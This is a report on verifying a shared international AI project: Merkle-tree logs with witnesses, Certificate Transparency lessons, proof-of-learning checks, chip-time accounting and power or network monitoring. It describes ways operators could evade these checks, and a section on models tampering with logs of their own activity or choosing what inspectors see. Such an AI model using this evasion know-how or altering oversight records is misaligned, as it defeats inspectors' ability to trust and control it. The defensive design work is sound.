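| Submitted by | Site operator, with signature |

A model usually consists of many files, so NVIDIA lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest. The project could log the hash of such a manifest.

It also matters who writes the entries. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a research prototype in which engineers submit their model, data and settings to a platform that takes hashes during training and signs the result. A production version could let each organisation register its own signing key. The founders should want both features, because a contractor that writes its own entries at the end of the week has had time to falsify them.

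### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone changes entry 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in entry 4. Updating entry 4 to match changes its hash too, so it no longer matches the one in entry 5, and so on to the end. A founder that has written down only the latest hash can therefore detect a change to any entry up to that point.

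But checking is slow, because to confirm that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the founder has to recompute nearly all of them. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until only one hash remains.

Here is a tree for eight entries with a toy hash. The hash combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, adding the products, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97.

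| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Whole log | 60 |
| Groups of four | 86, 38 |
| Pairs | 42, 89, 85, 73 |
| Single entries | 12, 40, 7, 33, 58, 21, 64, 15 |

Suppose the Netherlands wants proof that entry 3, whose hash is 7, is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of the numbers 33, 42 and 38. The Netherlands combines 7 with 33 to get 89, then 42 with 89 to get 86, then 86 with 38 to get 60, which matches the hash of the whole log. If someone had altered the entry so that its hash was 9, the same steps would have ended at 53.

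(Anyone can cheat with a toy hash by trying other numbers, but not with a real 32-byte one.)

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million, the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A chip or a key server can check this proof almost instantly without storing the log.

A consistency proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, and Canada wrote down its hash, 4. The operator now sends 86, 85 and 73. Canada combines 86 with 85 and gets 4, so those two numbers cover yesterday's log. Then it combines 85 with 73 to get 38, and 86 with 38 to get 60, today's hash. If the operator had changed entry 2 overnight, the 86 would have changed, and with a real hash no set of numbers would produce both days' hashes.

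*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the exact rules for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the number of levels in the tree, so at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for the million-entry log. The rules also require a 0 byte in front of every entry and a 1 byte in front of every pair of hashes before hashing. Without these bytes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.

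The operator regularly produces a log head by signing the hash of the whole log together with the number of entries. Once a founder holds a log head, the operator can't rewrite any entry it covers without producing a proof that fails.

### Split views

An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. Suppose technicians in Virginia want to open the weights without telling the other founders. The chips won't open them without a log entry, so the operator keeps one version of the log with the entry, for the chips, and another without it, for Tokyo and Berlin. Each version only grows, so every proof still works. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this "split view" defeats their checks, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The nine founders can't trust the operator in this way, because it might answer to the host government.

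Witnesses remove most of the need for that trust. A witness is an independent party that keeps a record of the last log head it signed. It countersigns a new one only if the operator provides a valid consistency proof from the old head to the new. Each founder would run a witness in its own country, and chips and key servers would reject any log head without enough countersignatures. To get both versions of the log accepted, the operator would have to find enough witnesses for each. If it shows both to the same honest witness, that witness will have two conflicting log heads signed by the operator, which it can show to everyone.

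The format is simple enough that the sample in *tlog cosignature*, a public specification, fits on five lines: the log's name, the number of entries (20,852,163), the hash, the log's signature and one witness's signature.

A countersignature means only that this witness hasn't seen a conflicting version of the log. A new witness hasn't seen any earlier version, so its first signature provides little assurance. A founder that replaces its witness should therefore start the new one from the last log head the old one signed. Witnesses also don't check the content of entries, so they would countersign a log that recorded a theft.

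### How many witnesses must sign

If a log head needs countersignatures from seven of nine witnesses, two conflicting versions need fourteen in total, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. The table gives this minimum for other thresholds, and the time each year when too few witnesses would be online, assuming that each is offline 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

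| Countersignatures required | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Absences that stop the log | Stoppage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | Under a second |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 40 seconds |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 40 minutes |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 30 hours |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 32 days |

A threshold of seven of the nine witnesses looks right. Möller reached the same number by different reasoning on the mailing list of the Sigsum logging project. He wanted a threshold *k* such that *k* honest witnesses are enough to keep the log running and to rule out a split view, whatever the rest do. That takes more than two thirds of the witnesses, or seven of nine. With a threshold of six, six honest witnesses aren't enough, because the other three could sign both versions of the log while the honest ones split evenly between them.

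The need for five double signers is a concern because this project has five English-speaking founders, who might act together. They could maintain a split view if they also kept the other four members divided into two pairs that never compared what they had seen. That seems unlikely to last long, since governments can easily contact each other.

The founders can do better by inviting outsiders to run witnesses, though they can't hand out key shares as freely. A witness handles only hashes and signatures, so a university in Switzerland or Brazil could run one without learning any secrets. With four outside witnesses and a threshold of ten out of thirteen, seven witnesses would have to double-sign to create a split view, and four would have to be absent to stop the log. The expected stoppage falls to about three and a half minutes a year.

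Members can also catch a split view by comparing log heads among themselves. *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* (Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul, 2026) proposes something similar for messaging apps, whose users currently depend on a few outside auditors to notice if the company shows different people different lists of encryption keys. In the project, each founder's server already renews the model's licence every ten minutes, and each renewal could include the latest log head the server has seen.

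A device that an attacker has cut off from all others can't compare its view of the log with theirs. Dahlberg (2026), in *Follow up from weekly meet*, gives the example of the locked iPhone for which the FBI wanted Apple to write special software in 2016. Even in an evidence room, a phone could refuse any update that lacked witnesses' countersignatures. Chips in a seized data centre could do the same if their makers built in this check. A government that forced NVIDIA to sign malicious firmware would then also have to put the firmware in a log that all the founders could see, or corrupt enough witnesses.

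### Logging secrets

Much of what belongs in the log is secret. The founders may not want the contractor's training code, or a description of how the model helped a tester design a pathogen, in a record that nine governments can read. They can log a hash of each file instead and show the file itself to inspectors later.

A plain hash doesn't hide a short result such as "pass" or "fail", so the evaluator adds a salt, a random number of, say, 32 bytes, and logs the hash of the file and salt together. To reveal the result later, the evaluator gives inspectors the file and the salt, and they recompute the hash. The evaluator can't swap in a better result, because it couldn't find another file and salt that produce the same hash. The salt also stops readers from noticing that two entries refer to the same file.

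If the owner hashes a large file as a Merkle tree, they can reveal part of it for checking without revealing the rest. For a training set of a billion documents, the log needs only the top hash, and an inspector can check one document with an inclusion proof of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the training of scientific models, similarly logs one hash for all the copies of the weights saved in each epoch (one pass through the training data).

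Hashes take up almost no space compared with the files they are computed from. Each saved copy of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes 2 terabytes. A thousand copies take 2 petabytes, but their hashes take 32 kilobytes. A copy from which training can resume must also include the training algorithm's running averages, which can make it about seven times as large, so a thousand of those might take 14 petabytes. At an assumed $50 per terabyte, the disks would cost $100,000 for 2 petabytes and $700,000 for 14.

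*SciCheck* saves space by keeping only the segments that it later draws for checking. A university may need to do this, but a project that spends billions on a training run doesn't. It should keep everything, because inspectors may think of a new question years later, and if the file is gone, they can't answer it from the hash.

Any of a thousand saved copies could be stolen, though, and the later ones are nearly as good as the finished model. The project should encrypt each copy under the founders' shared key and log two hashes, one of the encrypted file and one of the weights inside. The first lets the storage site check that its file is intact without being able to read it, and the second stays valid if the founders re-encrypt the file under a new key.

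Someone could also destroy or hide an embarrassing file and claim it was lost. The treaty should count a failure to open an entry as a breach, and the project should keep each file and its salt in at least two countries, so that an accidental fire at one site doesn't destroy the only copy and look like a cover-up.

Even when a log contains only hashes, the timing of its entries can reveal activity. A burst of entries at three in the morning suggests that a training run has started or gone wrong. If the founders want to hide the pace of work from outsiders, they can show the full list of entries only to members and give outside witnesses just the log heads and proofs.

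Ideally, the chips would take the hashes themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests having individual chips occasionally save and sign a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or just its hash. The paper rates this as feasible within one to five years. The founders could then compare these records with the operator's own entries. The method might be useful even on existing chips, though they are less secure.

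### What Certificate Transparency caught

The best evidence on how such logs perform over many years comes from the web. A browser checks that it has reached a bank's real site by examining the site's certificate, which must be signed by a certification authority, an organisation that the browser trusts. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. A team led by Google responded with Certificate Transparency, described in RFC 6962 in 2013 and later revised in RFC 9162. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs.

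The logs exposed a large certificate authority quite early. On 14 September 2015, a branch of Symantec issued a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later that Google had found it in the logs. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) recounts that Google then found several more with the logs and "a few minutes of work". A second audit by Symantec found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, which meant the first count had missed 99 per cent of the total.

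Browsers then required logging for only one class of certificate, so the logs could not have shown the whole problem. They mainly gave outsiders a reason to doubt the company's account. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

A less flattering case came to light in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued without permission for the address of Cloudflare's own DNS service between February 2024 and August 2025. The certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare sells a service that watches those logs, but its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, and the company had left some alerts off because there were too many. Cloudflare also misfiled the first two reports from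 outsiders.

The founders could easily repeat this mistake. Each of the nine governments may assume that another is reading the log, and the smaller ones may not have staff to spare. The treaty should name at least two teams, answerable to different founders, that must review every access to the weights within a day. It should also require that the teams be tested occasionally with a planted entry.

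### How the logs failed

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which put an end to the log. He lists no dishonest operator among the causes, and he attributes the logs' broken guarantees to innocent operational mistakes.

The most common problem came from older logs issuing a receipt immediately and promising to add the certificate within about a day. Some logs fell behind, and others never added the certificate. This design probably accounts for ten of the 23 failures. The remedy is to add the entry and sign the new log head before issuing the receipt. A project log should certainly work this way, even if an approval takes a few seconds longer.

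A single wrong bit ended a log called Yeti 2022. *How CT Logs Fail* reports that in June 2021 a monitoring program recomputed the hash of the log's first 65,569,149 entries and got a different answer from the published one. The error was in the stored hash of entry 65,562,066. The operator couldn't repair it because the log head already covered the damaged hash, and a repair would have required finding a certificate that produced that hash. O'Brien (2021) announced the log's retirement in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*. According to Ibarra Lopez (2025) in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, the log's successor, Yeti 2025, also suffered unrecoverable errors, and Google retired it in July 2025.

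An operator can also lose control of its signing key. DigiCert (2020) shut down a log after finding that attackers might have obtained the key through a flaw in other software on its servers. In a witnessed log, a thief with that key would still need seven countersignatures.

The web can tolerate failed logs because each certificate is in several logs and expires fairly soon. A shared AI project needs its history for decades, so it should run at least two logs, in different countries and on different software, and send every entry to both. If one fails, the members can freeze it and start a new log whose first entry is the last good log head. Each founder should also keep a complete copy and recompute the hashes, as the monitoring program did for Yeti.

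### What the logs cost

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, was paying nearly a million dollars a year for cloud services to run its older logs. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, attributes most of the cost to keeping them in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each. One test log failed when it reached its database's 16-terabyte limit.

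Newer logs store the tree as ordinary files that anyone can download. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) reports that one server could comfortably handle the writing for each log. It also quotes an estimate that a log run by Filippo Valsorda, who led the new design, costs about $10,000 a year. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only these newer logs.

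The nine-founder project would need much less. If it made 10,000 one-kilobyte entries a day, the log would grow by less than 4 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Nearly all of the expense would come from guarding the log and paying people to read it.

### Logs for AI models and software today

Several large systems outside AI already depend on logs like these. The Go programming language has one for software packages, so that everyone who downloads a given version gets the same file. WhatsApp has one for its users' encryption keys, and *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) describes how Cloudflare audits that log.

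For AI models, the logs now in use record publication. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, gives a developer a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, then stores the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a rogue insider therefore can't secretly release a model in the company's name. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for software security, describes a model-sharing site that logs every signing this way. Such a log would help the founders tell an official model from an imitation, but it records little of what happens before publication. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has compromised the machines that trained the model (Google, 2025).

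Logging the training itself is still mostly research, and *AIBoMGen* and *SciCheck* are prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign certificates linking a model to the exact code and data that produced it, but reports that only a limited version exists. *Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, which records the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) in a Merkle tree at the operating system level. The paper also cites an older design whose proofs took only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events, so proof size is unlikely to be the obstacle.

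Other pieces exist only as drafts. Sharif's draft covers training data, weights, deployments and individual answers. Another draft, from the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, specifies a log that its operator writes and outside witnesses check. This is close to what the founders need, but anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and most drafts never become standards.

Witnesses are further along, though not finished. transparency.dev, a site run by Google's logging team, lists staging witnesses that are already running and says the team is still preparing its production witness. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* reports the same situation for an independent Swiss operator, whose staging witness handled 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second in a load test. Nine governments could therefore run witnesses for one project's logs on very modest machines, but they would be early users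 of the software and should expect faults.

### A blockchain or a witnessed log

People often suggest using a blockchain for this purpose, which is also a tamper-evident log. Many computers hold copies and agree on new entries through a common procedure, so no single operator controls the record. This is valuable among strangers who have no treaty and no other way to settle a dispute, but nine governments that have already agreed on members, votes and keys don't have that problem.

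A public blockchain is also a poor place to store secrets. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) keeps the records private and publishes only the top hash of their Merkle tree. Used this way, the blockchain is in effect one more witness. The founders could publish one log head a day on a public chain, where it would cost little and be hard for any of them to erase. But approvals shouldn't wait for this, because strangers would then control how fast the project runs.

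A private blockchain run by the nine founders is a more serious alternative. Its one real advantage is that an operator can't refuse an entry it dislikes, because the members jointly decide what goes in. The standard methods work only if fewer than a third of the members are dishonest, which means at most two of nine. *Right to History* describes special hardware that raises the limit to just under half, or four of nine, and slows the system by only about 4 per cent. But all nine members then depend on that hardware, and on a more complicated program that has to keep working in nine capitals.

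The witnessed log is the better choice here, mainly because it is simpler. To deal with refused entries, the founders can let any member submit to any of the project's logs. If an operator still refuses, the member can send its signed entry directly to the other members, who can stop renewing licences until the entry is logged.

Neither kind of log ensures that its entries are true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists among common misconceptions the belief that recording the source of a model's data on a blockchain proves the data came from there.

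### Keeping the log out of the model's reach

An AI model might also alter the record. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. A model that can do this shouldn't be able to reach the machines that record what it does.

The log servers should therefore run on separate hardware, with separate administrators, and accept entries through a one-way data connection. Devices outside the model's control, such as the guarantee processors or the network equipment, should write the entries about its activity. The model also shouldn't write or update the log's software, though this rule may be hard to keep once AI writes most of a developer's code.

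Witnesses protect an entry only after they have countersigned a log head that covers it. If they sign once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to delete the evidence. Signing every minute would cut that to a minute. Even then, a model could bury one important entry under a hundred thousand true but trivial ones without altering the log. The servers should therefore limit how many entries any one machine can cause, and log when a machine reaches that limit.

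The founders shouldn't have the model read the log for them, even though it would be faster and cheaper than staff, because a model whose conduct is in question shouldn't choose what its inspectors see. They could reasonably use an older, separate model to sort the entries, but people should read every entry about access to the inspected model's weights.

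## Checking that the log matches what the computers did

Technicians in Virginia could log the hash of one dataset and train on another, and every witness would still countersign. They could also train a second model without logging it. Inspectors can test a log entry by repeating part of the work it describes. An unlogged run has no entry to test, so inspectors can find it only by showing that the logged work doesn't account for everything the chips did.

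### Training transcripts

A training transcript records the data, code, settings and intermediate weights that let inspectors repeat parts of a training run. A very simple model might have a single weight, which starts at 0, and make each prediction by multiplying its input by that weight. After each example, the training code multiplies the error by the input and adds a tenth of the result to the weight.

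| Step | Input | Right answer | Error | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5.4 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.62 | 1.542 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.916 | 2.1252 |

To check step 3, an inspector starts from the weight of 1.38, runs the logged example and should get 1.542. If the operator had secretly trained on a right answer of 5 instead of 3, the weight after that step would have been 1.742, and the logged data wouldn't reproduce it.

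Jia and colleagues proposed this method, called proof of learning, in 2021. In a real run, the saved copies of the weights divide the work into segments. The operator must log the hash of each copy before it learns which segments the inspectors will check. Otherwise, it could forge all the other segments. To make the choice unpredictable, each of the nine founders can log a salted hash of a random number. They then all reveal their numbers and use the sum to choose the segments. The choice is unpredictable if at least one founder is honest, provided the treaty treats a refusal to reveal as a breach.

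*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for a customer to check a company's training inside a trusted execution environment. Each block of work depends only on the saved values at its edges, so many machines can check different blocks at once.

The machine that repeats a segment needs the weights in readable form. A cluster in Japan could check work done in Virginia, but it would hold copies of a nearly finished model and would have to be guarded as well as the original site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, suggests a "trusted cluster". The inspectors supply and run the chips, while the owner of the data controls what leaves the building, which might be only a yes or a no.

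### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, they find at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a true segment, and the forger escapes detection only if every check does. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a false segment, inspectors need 59 checks if 5 per cent of the segments are false, about 300 if 1 per cent are, and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are.

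The number of checks hardly depends on the number of segments, so dividing the run more finely saves inspectors money, but the operator then has to store more copies. The table assumes a $1 billion run and the earlier storage figures of 14 terabytes per saved copy and $50 per terabyte.

| Segments | Share of the run repeated by 300 checks | Cost of repeating | Cost of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | $300 million | $0.7 million |
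| 20,000 | 1.5% | $15 million | $14 million |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | $3 million | $70 million |

Using about 20,000 segments costs the least, bringing the total to roughly 3 per cent of the cost of training. That seems a reasonable amount to spend to know what went into the model. A cluster with 1.5 per cent as many chips as the main one could keep up with the checking during training.

### Why honest recomputations differ

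Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and not always in the same order, so someone who honestly repeats a segment may get slightly different weights.

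Inspectors can allow for random variation by accepting any result within a tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* uses hashes only to confirm that the inspector has the logged files, and requires the numbers to match only approximately. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. But any tolerance would let a forger make some changes undetected, and nobody has shown how much harm those changes could do in a very large model.

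Removing the variation would be better. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on computers that give the same result every time. On NVIDIA's chips, fixing the order of addition slows the computation somewhat. The code would also have to keep that order the same on any number of chips, because a small checking cluster would otherwise divide the sums differently from the main one. The founders could require both in the contract with the company that builds the model.

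Exact repetition is easier for a finished model answering questions. Baker and colleagues' method is to record the random numbers used to choose each word, repeat whole batches of questions together, use the same rounding and do the arithmetic in whole numbers. Questions are repeated in their original batches because some models process a question differently depending on what else arrives at the same time. Inspectors could then confirm that the answers came from the approved model.

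### Forged transcripts

A matching segment shows that the logged code and data lead from one saved copy of the model to the next. But a forger can often pass that test without having trained the model as the transcript describes.

Suppose a contractor starts a permitted run, logs the first half, then swaps in weights that it trained elsewhere on forbidden data and finishes the run with permitted data. Only the segment containing the swap would fail a check, and inspectors who check 300 of 20,000 segments have a 1.5 per cent chance of picking it. They can catch the swap by measuring how far the weights moved between each saved copy and the next, and looking for a jump. This takes much less work than training and can cover the whole run.

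A cleverer forger works backwards from the weights it wants to present, looking for starting weights, data or an order of examples that would appear to produce them. Inspectors can make this much harder by requiring the operator to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a random number that nobody knows in advance. They can also test whether each saved copy of the model remembers the examples it has just seen, as models tend to do. If a copy does no better on the latest batch than on batches still to come, the training history is probably fake.

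These checks suit training on a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own data during training, so nobody can shuffle that data beforehand. This is a serious gap because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning.

The code can also be misleading. A program described as training code might only copy in finished weights hidden in the data, and it would do the same when inspectors ran it. Baker and colleagues would require the code to have the standard structure of training, with separate functions for making predictions, calculating the direction in which to adjust the weights, and adjusting them. Inspectors could then replace the function that calculates the direction with their own and compare the results.

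Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find an attack that gets past them. But a forger would have to get past all the defences at once, and would also have to hide the computing time used to build the forgery.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In principle, the operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had trained the model correctly without revealing the weights or the data. Such a proof is a short file that lets a reader check that a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else. It would remove the need for a trusted cluster, and it would need no numerical tolerance because it covers exact arithmetic.

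The obstacle is the time it takes to make a proof. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights, on a batch of 16 pictures. An ordinary AI chip might do that step in a hundredth of a second, so the proof would take about 90,000 times as long. Checking the proof took 0.13 seconds, however long the training run had been. Proofs for finished models take less time relative to model size, but they are still slow. zkLLM, another 2024 system, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights.

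Repeating a sample of segments adds a few per cent to the cost of training, so the founders should choose this method. In April 2026, Ansari still counted cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of his twenty mechanisms. Zero-knowledge proofs may become useful sooner for small, sensitive calculations, such as showing that a secret test score is above an agreed level.

Even a perfect proof covers only the run that the operator chose to declare.

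### Accounting for all the chip time

To find undeclared work, inspectors compare the computing the chips could have done with the computing recorded in the log. They start with an inventory, which is easier for a shared project because it buys its own chips. The members already have serial numbers and delivery records, and can check these by visiting the sites and counting the chips. They should count every kind of processor, since consumer graphics chips might also be used to break the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer chips could be used this way.

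Next, the inspectors work out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. They divide the number of operations in the declared run by the chip's maximum speed and by its utilisation, the share of that maximum it reaches in practice. Suppose 100,000 chips can each do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and reach 40 per cent of that during training. In 90 days they can do about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the log records only 7.4 × 10²⁶, about 5 per cent of the chip time is unaccounted for.

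The operator can explain the gap by claiming a utilisation of 38 per cent instead of 40, which would be hard to disprove. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. An operator could also pad its code with useless calculations and skip them when nobody was checking. Inspectors can narrow the range by modelling the declared run on the same kind of chips, but an error of several per cent is likely to remain.

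An error of that size matters more as the project grows. If inspectors can't see the last 5 per cent, a host with 1,000 chips can hide 50 of them, while a host with a million can hide 50,000.

Power meters provide a separate estimate of how much computing the chips did. A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, so an operator can't pass off thousands of working chips as spares for long. Converting power into a number of operations is harder, because the power used per operation depends on the kind of arithmetic, the traffic to memory and the temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, it noticed that its chips ran 1 to 2 per cent faster or slower depending on the time of day.

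### Recognising training from a chip's current

Different kinds of work also leave different patterns in a chip's electric current. Training repeats a cycle in which the chips process a batch and then update the weights. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but only among users who weren't trying to hide it. He found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

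Three studies from 2026 tested methods of checking what computers did against people who were hiding something. The newest, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), also summarises the other two. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's current with 97 per cent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent using measurements from inside the chips. Both methods relied on examples of training and failed against some disguises that weren't in those examples. When the operator used a light form of fine-tuning and diluted it with other work, detection fell to 43 per cent in one study and to between 48 and 88 per cent in the other. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98 per cent by adding a test for each update of the weights.

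Kimpson clamped a probe to the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the signal while the chip was answering questions, reading prompts or idle. His software, which was given no examples of training, then flagged anything that looked different from these recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

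At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about three false alarms a second, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single alarm. A hidden run on 5,000 chips would still stand out if it set off thousands of alarms together, so inspectors should look for clusters and ignore most single alarms. But an operator who knew this would start the chips a few at a time to avoid causing a cluster.

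The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. The software sets its alarm level so that about 5 per cent of them would exceed it. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of these recordings, the alarm level rose so much that the software missed one kind of hidden training entirely and raised no alarms on permitted work. The software still caught undisguised training, so a test using undisguised training wouldn't have exposed the problem. Inspectors must therefore control what the chip is doing when they make the recordings.

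Kimpson's model was tiny, with 168 million weights, and he didn't test an operator who adjusted the disguise to evade the detector. The method also depends on training looking different from the declared work. It might work well in a data centre declared to be answering users' questions, but in one declared to be training, an undeclared training run would look much like the declared one.

### Memory checks and network taps

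A hidden model has to take up space in the chips' memory. Baker and colleagues suggest filling that memory with random data and checking that the chips can return it. Suppose a hidden model takes up 20 of a chip's 180 gigabytes of memory. The chip then has room for only eight ninths of the random data, so if inspectors ask for 50 randomly chosen pieces, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that it holds them all. The answers must arrive within thousandths of a second, or the chip could fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere.

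The check interrupts the declared work because loading 180 gigabytes over a 400-gigabit connection takes nearly four seconds, and the chip then has to reload its own data. The founders could tolerate this interruption on a few chips at a time. An operator who knew when a check was coming could move the hidden model off the chip first.

Network taps copy or fingerprint data passing along a cable. Taps between the chips would be the most useful, because chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. But the fastest links carry terabytes a second, often inside a single sealed package, and tapping them would require redesigning the hardware. Taps between servers would be easier to fit but would capture less. Even that traffic would fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such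 samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Taps at the edge of the data centre are closer to practical use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving the site. Inspectors can later pick some of the hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data and show that declared work accounts for it. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

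An operator could smuggle data out in the unused parts of ordinary messages or in the intervals between them. The gateway overwrites the unused parts with random numbers that both sides helped to choose, and evens out the time between messages. Simple optical splitters let the operator see everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the gateway, though they expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. It is meant to stop the results of an undeclared run from leaving by cable, but it would not stop the run itself or someone carrying the results out on a disk. A host that used the hidden model inside the building would also need to send out very little data.

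### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers, three that depend on equipment and three that depend on people. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness in July 2025 | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that the chips actually used | On sale, but probably breakable | Open, well-tested designs that chipmakers adopt; software that recognises disguised models |
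| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Strongest versions need new hardware | Suitable taps; a way to match traffic to code; trusted clusters |
| Power and other sensors, with recomputation | Unexplained chip time; results that nobody can reproduce | Could be added to existing chips, but the methods are incomplete | Tests for forged code and data; better predictions of speed and power use; tamper-proof enclosures |
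| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know and will report | Usable soon | None listed |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between staff and the log | Usable soon | None listed |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Already in use | None listed |

The last three rows are marked "none listed" partly because the study is unclassified. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of those three unclear, and expect states to be able to get around the first three until research has made substantial progress. Funding for that research has been scarce. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, about the cost of renting 100,000 chips for a day.

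In a study published the same month, Harack and colleagues give a more definite estimate of five years. They would install simple, single-purpose checking devices in the data centres and send the evidence to a jointly inspected site for confidential analysis. For meters built into the chips, Ansari cites a longer estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for the chips to become widespread. The total of 5.5 to 8 years overlaps with the 3.7 to 7.9 years that Petrie and Aarne give for their own design. Much of the difference comes from whether the equipment can be added to chips already in use.

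Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least ready. Those he considers usable today, such as cloud companies' billing records, mostly depend on the operator being honest. A shared project is in a better position than a treaty between rivals, because its members can install sensors before a data centre opens and refuse to buy chips that lack the right features. They should do both from the start.

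The six layers may also be less independent than they look. If each of three layers missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it 2.7 per cent of the time, but only if they failed for unrelated reasons. A host government controls the doors, the power supply and the local staff, so it could interfere with several layers at once.

Of the three technical layers, the sensors have had the most testing since then. The taps now have a detailed design, but no one has built a device yet.

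### Staff interviews and whistleblowing

A large training run involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the technicians who build and maintain the data centres. Any of these people might notice a false log entry, and they could report it without special hardware.

Most employees never see the log, so they can't tell when it is false. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, an employee visits an office that the inspectors control and reads the entries about their own work on a supervised computer. The inspectors can't see the screen, which protects the project's secrets, and neither can the employer, which protects the employee. The employee then reports whether the entries are right.

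A host that watches its staff could identify anyone who asked for such a meeting. The project should therefore send everyone in the relevant jobs to regular meetings of the same length, so that an engineer who reports a secret run spends no longer there than a colleague who reports nothing.

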